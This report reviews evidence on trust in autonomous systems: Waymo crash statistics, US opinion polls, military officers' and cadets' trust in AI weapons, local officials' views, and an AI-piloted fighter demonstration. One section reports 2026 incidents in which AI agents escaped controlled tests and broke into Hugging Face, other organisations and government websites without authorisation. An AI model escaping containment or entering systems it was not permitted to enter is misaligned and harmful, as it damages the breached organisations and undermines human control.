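The best independent comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. Teoh and colleagues at the institute studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

Robotaxis are hard to compare with human drivers mainly because their crashes are reported differently. Robotaxi companies had to tell the federal government about almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each robotaxi incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They could calculate the rate of such crashes per mile only for Waymo, because no other company publishes adequate mileage data. Excluding motorways, Waymo's cars had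 driven about 50 million miles without a human driver, and people had driven about 222 billion miles in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Crashes with a known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Running into the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
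| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and Austin had too few crashes for a useful comparison.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement, because they set aside 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents as too minor to report. For Waymo to crash at the same rate as human drivers, about 203 incidents would have to be reportable, more than three times as many as they counted. An error that large seems unlikely, especially as they counted every doubtful case as reportable.

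The injury figure makes Waymo look somewhat better than it should. Nobody was inside the car in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it easier to beat.

There is little evidence on crashes like the one in Tempe. Waymo's one collision with a pedestrian in 50 million miles is consistent with its cars being much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous. No one died in a crash involving a driverless Waymo during the study, but human drivers were in only about one fatal crash per 45 million miles on the same kinds of road. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no deaths in that period.

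Tesla has driven too few unsupervised miles for the comparison. It began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with staff in the cars, and by late July 2026 its cars had driven about 380,000 miles unsupervised, according to Electrek. Human drivers would have had one or two reportable crashes over that distance, so a good or bad early record could easily be luck.

### Whether safety figures change minds

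News about crashes can get worse while the cars get safer. Waymo had 16 reportable driverless crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but its crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles because the fleet drove more than four times as far. A newspaper reader who keeps a rough count of crashes would conclude that the cars were becoming more dangerous. If failures also affect trust more than successes do, as they did in the laboratory, unreported safe miles will do little to correct that impression.

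Waymo's spokesman Ethan Teicher told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that more data of the quality in the IIHS study would help build public trust, and Axios called the study's result a key milestone for earning it. Both claims are assumptions, because the study measured crashes and not opinions. A survey experiment could test them directly.

The closest experimental evidence is the drone study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in which most people chose the autonomous drone after reading that it was less likely to hit civilians. That is encouraging for Waymo, but the study presented the error rates as facts about an imaginary mission, whereas real passengers have to believe the safety figures and be willing to ride in the car.

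Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected autonomous vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The public says it wants something more modest. In the Cox survey, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver (Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026)). A 68% reduction in crashes overall would seem to meet that standard. Many of these people may not have heard the figure, or may not believe it. Others may want something the figure doesn't cover, since 61% of the same group were uncomfortable with having no human driver. Crash rates also don't cover the concern of San Francisco officials who ask what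 the cars will do in an emergency, because a robotaxi that blocks a street without hitting anything does not count as a crash.

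## What the AI agent break-ins of 2026 did to public opinion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Neither company knew about the break-in at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

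On 30 July, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic said that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In early September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. By 25 September, OpenAI had also admitted that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

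The break-ins were publicised failures of human control, since nobody had given the agents permission to enter these systems. But nobody died, and few people could have noticed any effect on their own lives.

### Polls that repeated a question

The clearest comparison comes from two telephone polls by Quinnipiac University, both titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first, of 1,397 adults in March, found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The second, published on 30 September, found 53%.

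Reuters and the polling company Ipsos found a small change in the other direction. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 36% in August and 39% in a four-day online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. The September figure was the highest since they began asking in March. The margin of error was 3 points.

Other pollsters last repeated their questions before the break-ins became public. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (margin of error 1.8 points). Pew released the results in August and September but conducted the interviews on 22–28 June, so the results can't show any effect of the break-ins.

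| Answer | Earlier poll | Later poll | When the break-ins became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | After both polls |
| The same | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Between the polls |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | After both polls |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | After both polls |
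| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | After both polls |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Mostly before both polls |

Only the second row compares opinion before the break-ins with opinion after them. Two polls with Quinnipiac's March margin of error can differ by nearly five points by chance, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. A large national shift on this question is very unlikely.

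The big increase came before the break-ins. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points and the share expecting job losses rose by 14. The nine-point rise in expected harm between the first and last Quinnipiac polls had all happened by March, though someone comparing only those two polls might attribute it to the break-ins.

The three-point rise that Reuters and Ipsos found could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it doesn't measure the full effect of the break-ins, because the August figure came after the first disclosures.

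*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a report by the polling company YouGov, offers some evidence on the other side. In its survey of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This need not contradict Quinnipiac's result, because someone can decide that AI agents are a serious danger to computer networks and still expect AI to help her write emails. The break-ins are also more closely related to serious risks than to daily life, so they should have more effect on people's answers about risks.

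YouGov interviews people who have signed up to answer surveys. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five recent surveys and excludes all such polls because their results can be badly biased. His example is a poll of volunteers in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. This is a good reason to distrust a single figure from volunteers, but a constant bias matters less when measuring change over time, as with GrowSF's polls in San Francisco.

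### What could hide an effect

Opinion may have been too negative to fall much further. In Pew's June survey, only 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. But this can't fully explain why Quinnipiac found no change. In March, 34% of its respondents still expected AI to do more good than harm. The break-ins could have lowered that figure, but it was again 34% in September.

Quinnipiac's question about harm doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so people who already had a negative view could have become more frightened without changing their answer. Ipsos used a scale that does measure strength of feeling when it surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post* on 9–13 October. Roser reports that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Repeating this question after another incident could reveal changes that a choice between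 harm and good would miss.

Many Americans may not have heard about the break-ins. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed a different story, the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. If 40% of adults knew about the break-ins and one in ten of them switched to expecting more harm than good, the national figure would rise by four points, which a pair of Quinnipiac polls could not reliably detect.

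Trust could also have fallen and recovered before Quinnipiac's second poll. Tapiro and colleagues found that trust in driverless cars took about a month to recover after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. The second poll appeared more than two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it could have missed a similar fall and recovery in late July and August. The later disclosures make a complete recovery less likely, but the two polls can't rule it out.

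Even so, Quinnipiac's figures would have clearly shown a change as large as the one after the Tempe crash, when the share of Americans who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose by 14 points. Opinion probably changed more after Tempe because the crash killed somebody and pollsters then asked about self-driving cars specifically. "AI" covers chatbots, medical software and much else, so one company's agents may have little effect on how people answer a question about AI in general.

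The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a useful baseline for later research. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked the same core questions of 1,330 adults in February and March and of 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Nearly all of the second survey took place before the first disclosure. A third survey with the same questions would show how far opinion had moved since, and the first two show how much it was already changing.

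### What could imitate an effect

An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in September over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and company leaders called for slower development in the same weeks. If concern did rise between August and September, these warnings could have caused it as easily as the break-ins. The effects of the warnings and the break-ins are also hard to separate in principle, because a warning about dangerous AI is more believable when AI agents have just attacked somebody.

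AI was also an issue in the campaign for the 3 November midterm elections, largely because of data centres, the huge collections of computers that AI companies need. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, Americans opposed having one built in their community by 65% to 24%. When opponents were offered three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. People with these complaints may well tell a pollster that AI is bad for society, whether or not they fear it will escape human control.

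Fear of job losses is another source of negative opinion about AI. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) said this was his main concern, and imagined self-driving trucks running day and night along his motorway. He also mentioned *Terminator*, a film in which robots turn on humanity. A pollster who asks only whether he is worried about AI can't tell which of these fears explains his answer.

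Political loyalties also make it harder to tell how much the break-ins changed opinion. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If the break-ins had been the main cause, we would expect at least some increase among conservatives, who could read the same news. Democrats were already more worried than Republicans in Pew's June survey, before the break-ins, when 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

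Differences between pollsters can make it look as if the break-ins reassured people. In YouGov (2026), a poll from 9–11 May, 71% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In late September, 64% said so in a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. This gap probably does not reflect a real fall in concern. The two organisations recruit people differently, and 8% of AP-NORC's respondents said AI was developing too slowly, compared with 2% of YouGov's, which suggests that the samples or the questions differed for reasons unrelated to the news.

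### Autonomous agents and human misuse

Even after the break-ins, Americans worried more about people misusing AI than about agents acting on their own. In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people misusing them. It is based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

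This view is sensible for someone who has read about crimes committed with AI for years but about runaway agents for only two months. But neither survey shows whether the gap narrowed after the break-ins. If only 20% had feared agents more in the spring, 33% would be a large increase.

The most widely quoted result of the autumn has the same limitation. In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. These figures are not directly comparable with those from March, when 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned about AI, because the March question did not mention human survival. People could have been thinking of jobs or faked videos.

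Roser concludes from the September figures that 73% of Americans believe AI could threaten the survival of humanity. That is roughly right, but the figures don't measure how likely people think this is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned, and might still worry much more about losing her job.

### Trust in the systems and in the companies

The break-ins gave people reasons to doubt both AI agents and the companies that tested them. The agents did something nobody had authorised, and the companies failed to contain them. Someone might trust a company's agents less but think better of the company for disclosing the incident.

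In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 21% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as in April 2025. Yet over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%.

When pollsters asked people to assume that an AI tool was more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both to read them, 14% wanted only the human, and 3% wanted only the AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a lack of trust in AI. That may be too harsh on the people who wanted both, because a human and an AI that make different mistakes could do better together than either alone. Wanting only the human is harder to defend, because it means giving up the more accurate reader.

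Trust in the companies was low both before and after the break-ins. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI. In September, Quinnipiac asked about trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none. The shares with at least some trust, 27% and 24%, are close, but the questions are too different to show whether trust fell.

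Many Americans also suspected the companies' motives before the break-ins. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults, conducted on 13–15 May with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Large majorities thought AI companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. These people had less trust to lose when the companies' agents broke into other organisations. Their distrust may since have grown to include doubts about the companies' competence as well as their motives. By September, 73% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

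Few Americans trusted politicians to do better. In the CBS survey in May, two thirds thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's September survey of 2,140 adults (margin of error 2.9 points). Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, but 39% said they could trust neither. Thirty-one percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

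### Support for particular safeguards

Despite this distrust of politicians, most Americans want rules for AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Mentioning the slowdown makes this a better test than only asking whether people like safety. But support might have been lower if the question had mentioned a personal cost, such as higher prices.

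Support for standards extends well beyond people who expect AI to harm them. At most 14% of respondents did not support the standards, including those with no opinion. Even if all of them were among the 34% who expected AI to do more good than harm, about six in ten of those optimists would still have supported the standards. Pessimism about AI in daily life is therefore a poor measure of how many people want it regulated.

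People agree less on how far to slow development, and their answers depend heavily on the choices offered. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down, for a total of 77%. When Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing development would be good or bad, only 55% said good and 13% said bad, while about a third were unsure or gave no answer. Many in Quinnipiac's 77% probably have only a mild preference for a slowdown.

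In an AP-NORC poll on the government's priorities, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, but 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. A politician could therefore find support in both parties for rules on human control without persuading more Republicans that AI needs to slow down.

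Military targeting is one area where human control has a concrete meaning. In March, Quinnipiac found that 51% of Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Opposition was strongest in Generation Z, at 69%, while the oldest generation supported it by 47% to 32%. These figures are a useful baseline, but later changes may not be due to the break-ins, because the subject was already controversial before them. YouGov (2026), a poll from 6–9 March, found that more Americans supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools. Quinnipiac also didn't specify whether an officer would approve each target, so some opponents may accept AI that only suggests targets.

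## How military officers and elected officials come to trust AI

Unlike a citizen who tells a pollster whether she approves, an officer who lets an AI program help choose targets puts people at risk, most of them soldiers and civilians who had no say in the decision. A councillor who votes to allow robotaxis likewise accepts a risk for every pedestrian in the city, even if she never uses them.

Officials can also get better evidence. A defence ministry can order trials and read the results, and a senior official can ask to see a system in action, as the US Air Force secretary did when he flew in an AI-piloted fighter. But most officials don't run the tests themselves, so they have to trust the people who do.

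Military officers and elected officials also risk their careers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, writes that leaders who followed a machine's recommendations into a failed war could face anything from censure to removal from office or command. That risk gives them reason to be cautious and to want someone else's written approval. Rivalry pushes them towards using AI, because a general who turns down an autonomous weapon may have to fight an enemy who has one. Citizens face less of this pressure, since someone who avoids robotaxis loses little if her neighbour uses them.

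### What raises officers' trust

Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran a conjoint experiment in October 2023 with students at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The students are experienced officers, and the US military will pick future generals and admirals from among them. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports nearly 100 high-quality responses.

The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each then rated nine versions of the technology from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust). The versions varied randomly in nine ways: where the system operated (land, air or space), its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, how many civilians died, how many soldiers it saved, how much it helped the mission, who regulated it and which other country had it. The table shows the main results,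 converted to points on this scale.

| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths rise from 0–2 to the highest number tested | −1.24 |
| Precision rises from moderate to maximum | +0.44 |
| International regulation replaces no regulation | +0.36 |
| Full autonomy replaces control shared with a human | −0.36 |
| The system collects intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.28 |
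| Contribution to the mission rises from medium to high | +0.20 |
| A different platform, or a different country also using it | No significant change |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect, partly because their number varied so widely. One officer wrote that they would distrust any system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save two soldiers at most, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. The officers also read the death toll as a known outcome. A real commander has to decide before knowing how many people will die, so these ratings partly reflect how the officers judged the result, not just how much they trusted the system.

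The officers seem to care more about autonomy than the American public, whose support fell by only 0.13 points for fully autonomous systems in the experiment by Kreps and colleagues. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one measures trust and the other support, and most of the uses the public rated were civilian. Still, officers may have to answer for a machine's mistakes, which gives them good reason to want a say in what it does. They trusted systems that shared control with a human more than manually operated ones, and they were particularly wary of full autonomy when the system carried out strikes.

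Regulation also mattered to the officers, whereas Kreps and colleagues found that it made no difference to the public. Average trust was 3.7 under international regulation, which Lushenko emphasises, and 3.6 under American regulation, but the difference was not significant. The officers seem to have wanted regulation of some kind. One explanation is that the military trains them to follow the law of war. Another is self-protection, because rules set by others give a commander a defence when things go wrong. Lushenko found weak evidence that officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted the technology more, and he suggests that such approval may shield commanders from blame.

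In *Trust but verify*, only one of the average scores Lushenko reports fell below the neutral point of 3, although he describes the officers as sceptical. That score was 2.9, for the highest civilian death toll. Fully autonomous systems averaged about 3.4, as did systems of only moderate precision.

It is also doubtful that these results apply to strategic decisions, such as whether to start or escalate a war. The 2024 article presents the findings as evidence about trust on the battlefield, and the 2026 article presents what appears to be the same survey as evidence about "strategic-level" decisions. But the survey's scenario describes an army using a new technology in combat and doesn't mention using it to advise leaders. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level of war, and he invites anyone who disagrees to repeat the experiment with explicitly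 strategic scenarios. Until someone does, the results are best read as evidence about weapons and other battlefield systems.

### Approving systems they do not trust

A separate experiment at the same two colleges, also in October 2023, did distinguish between battlefield and strategic uses. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, randomly assigned officers to read about one of four kinds of military AI, or about military AI in general. In the four kinds, the AI either made battlefield decisions or helped plan the war, and either a human or a machine was in charge. Officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

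Trust was lowest when a machine was in charge of strategy, 18.8% lower than in the group that read the general description. When AI helped with strategy under human oversight, trust was 10.5% lower than in that group, though this difference is less certain. Support for machine-run strategy was also about 18% lower.

Lushenko calls combat in which machines direct soldiers "minotaur warfare," after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body. Officers supported it more than any other kind of AI-enabled warfare, and significantly more than they trusted it. Kreps and colleagues found the same trust paradox among the public.

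Lushenko's explanation is that American commanders expect the side that finds and hits targets faster to win the next major war, and the army and navy are planning on that basis. Officers may therefore feel obliged to support a kind of warfare that makes them uneasy.

Lushenko calls this a serious problem, but whether it is depends on what officers' support leads to. An officer can reasonably support buying and testing a weapon she does not trust yet, because testing is how she would find out whether to trust it. But if approval leads straight to deployment, soldiers who distrust the machine may leave it behind, or use it under orders and check it so often that it saves no time. Lushenko also asks whether officers might accept AI control of battlefield nuclear weapons without trusting it. His experiment did not test that, and he says the question needs far more research.

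The two experiments seem to disagree about rivalry. In one, officers who believed that other countries' adoption forced the United States to follow tended to trust military AI more. In the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had the same technology made no difference. The conjoint result is better evidence of cause, because officers who already like AI may be more inclined to believe in an arms race. One officer gave a reason to trust the technology less, saying that China might have developed countermeasures along with it. Rivalry may well make officers more willing to adopt a system even if it doesn't make them more confident that the system works.

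### Officer cadets in Australia and the United States

Younger officers will have to work with these systems for longer. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports an early 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. Galliott and Wyatt asked whether the trainees would be willing to deploy on a combat mission in a team that included robots, and described four levels of robot independence.

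Only 3% of trainees were unwilling when a human controlled every function of the robot, and 6% were unwilling when it could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. Willingness dropped to 52% once the robot could make preprogrammed decisions to use force in predefined areas. When it could use force independently, 42% of navy trainees, 48% of army trainees and 50% of air force trainees were unwilling. Galliott and Wyatt call this a significant majority, but the average weighted by the size of each service is about 47%. Many of the others were unsure, and only 13% were fully willing.

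Some of the reluctance seems to be a reaction to the word "robot". Galliott and Wyatt point out that the first two descriptions fit equipment Australian forces already use, such as remotely operated gun turrets, and doubt that any of these trainees would refuse to deploy with it.

The trainees also rated how much various risks affected their willingness. Accuracy was important to 86%, safety to 83%, loss of human control to 75.5% and accountability to 59%. Rosendorf and colleagues likewise found that error rates mattered more than accountability to the American public. Cost savings, which defence planners often cite in favour of autonomous systems, were important to only about a quarter of the trainees. Protecting their own side, allies and civilians mattered to more than 80%, but sparing enemy fighters mattered to fewer than 12%.

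Galliott and Wyatt recommend training that gets young officers used to working with autonomous systems. They argue that if a platoon commander distrusts a machine, her soldiers will too, and will probably ignore it or leave it behind. Such training is sensible if the exercises include the machines' failures, since training designed only to make officers comfortable could lead them to trust the machines too much.

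There are signs of that risk in the United States. In November 2023, Lushenko repeated his conjoint experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. The cadets trusted military AI more than the war-college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. The difference may come from age or experience, and a single survey of each group cannot separate the two.

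### How cadets handle a machine's advice

Attitude surveys can't show what officers would do when a machine gives bad advice. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automation, could lead an officer to attack the wrong target because a program recommended it. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust automation even when it is right, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

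Research on automation bias in national security began by studying the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied national security decisions using 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries. They found that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident and rely on it too much, while people who know more are better calibrated.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Then an adviser usually gave an opinion, and the cadets could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether it was right. They compared the cadets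 with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

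Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their military education. But the public got only 52% right in practice (first row of the table), when guessing would have got about 50%. People who can't do a task should take advice more often than people who can, so one part of the result, the cadets' reluctance to change their answers, may only reflect their skill.

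Skill does not explain the last two rows, though. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they read that the adviser was well tested, while the comparison group responded almost the same way to both advisers. The cadets had only the description to go on, and the adviser described as well tested was no more reliable than the other, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right. Officers who respond to claims about testing will make better decisions if the claims are true and worse ones if a supplier exaggerates.

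The comparison has other weaknesses. The public respondents came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The cadets were more likely than the public respondents to be men and to have studied science or engineering. Any of these differences could matter as much as military training.

The cadets' opinions fit the idea of informed caution. They were more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned toward agreeing.

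A machine's good record can make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Time pressure may make this worse. American forces reportedly used an AI targeting system called Maven extensively in the war against Iran to give senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. According to an article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, people working at such speeds will start to approve decisions in bundles and defer too much to AI. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but a ten-question classroom survey cannot reproduce that time pressure.

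### Local elected officials before and after ChatGPT

Elected officials deal more with rules than with weapons. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022.

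| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, far more than chance would explain in samples of this size. Officials also became much more pessimistic about AI's overall effect. But their expectations about specific effects between 2025 and 2050, such as more surveillance or fewer jobs, did not change significantly. Their support for specific policies, such as retraining workers or checking hiring software for bias, did not change significantly either.

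Officials may have come to feel that someone should act on AI without forming a new view of what it would do or which rules they wanted. Another possibility is that their views on specific policies did change, but the survey missed it. To keep the questionnaire short, Hatz and colleagues showed each official only five of the fifteen policies, so only about 170 people a year rated each one. Groups that small could easily have hidden a real change of ten points.

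The surveys can't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise in support, though it is an obvious explanation. Hatz and colleagues questioned different officials each year and had no comparison group unexposed to ChatGPT's release. In the year between surveys, companies also released other striking AI products, including GPT-4 and several image generators. State legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, so officials may have been responding to their colleagues and parties as much as to the technology.

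More than half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, which makes their support for regulation harder to interpret. Some may want rules because they understand the risks, while others may want a higher level of government to handle risks they don't understand. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about policy, so an official's expectations about AI are not enough to predict which laws she will vote for.

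### How close these samples are to the people who decide

Most of the war-college officers were between 36 and 55 and had served for a long time. Lushenko argues that their seniority gives them some influence over which technologies the military develops and how it trains people to use them. But fewer than 100 officers took part in the conjoint experiment, and he did not choose them to represent the armed forces. By his own account, the survey also did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a real crisis. Even a general may have to adopt a system she distrusts if civilian leaders order it.

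The cadets are decades away from the most senior posts, and by then both they and the technology will have changed. The local officials already make government decisions, but 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. They can still influence others, as when Seattle's AI guidelines helped shape Washington state law. Hatz and colleagues warn against assuming that state or federal politicians think as local officials do.

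Some of the findings probably extend to more senior people. War-college officers, Australian trainees and the American public all care about accuracy and human control, and Lushenko cites research in which senior British officers judged military AI by largely similar standards. Defence ministers are unlikely to ignore accuracy or human control. The exact levels of trust are much less likely to carry over, especially since all the officers and local officials answered before the AI agent break-ins of 2026.

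Averages are also hard to apply to people at the top. A president, a defence secretary and a few generals may decide whether to deploy an autonomous weapon, and any of them may be far more or less trusting than the average officer. With so few people involved, one person's experience of a system can change the decision.

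## Demonstrations staged for decision-makers

Only a few people decide whether to deploy a powerful system, so armed forces, companies and campaigners stage demonstrations to reassure or alarm them. To assess a demonstration, it helps to know who staged it, what the audience did and didn't see, and what they did afterwards.

### The Air Force secretary's flight

On 2 May 2024, Frank Kendall, then the civilian head of the US Air Force, sat in the front seat of a fighter jet while AI programs flew it in a mock dogfight over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The jet was the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 the Air Force modified to test autonomous flight. As Copp (2024) reports in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, the jet flew at more than 550 miles an hour and came within 1,000 feet of an F-16 with a human pilot.

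Air Force Secretary Kendall pressed a button on his control stick to start the automation in each of 10 or 12 set-ups, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024). He saw three versions of the AI. Nobody fired live weapons, and a safety pilot sat behind him, ready to take over. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* (Hatch and Kozaitis), the Air Force's own account, says that neither man touched the controls during the flight.

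The organisers had reasons to want the flight to go well. Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024) lists the company and the Air Force Test Pilot School among the hosts. Shield AI (2024), which develops AI pilots, says the aircraft carried its software. The Air Force also chose which journalists could watch. It admitted the Associated Press and NBC on condition that they published nothing until the flight was over. A spokeswoman said beforehand that it would bar The Washington Times (2024).

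Kendall had believed in automation for years. Before he became secretary, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, he wrote a classified book on the future of warfare for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and kept returning to the subject. On 9 April 2024, he told senators about the planned flight and said he hoped neither he nor the safety pilot would need to fly the plane, according to the West Point Association of Graduates' *AI-operated Fighter Jet Will Fly Air Force Secretary Kendall ’71* (2024). By then, the Air Force had asked Congress for $559 million for its autonomous combat drone programme, according to *Flying* magazine.

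After landing, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. He also said humans would always oversee the use of weapons. Six days later, he described the dogfights as "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and said the technology was "not quite ready yet".

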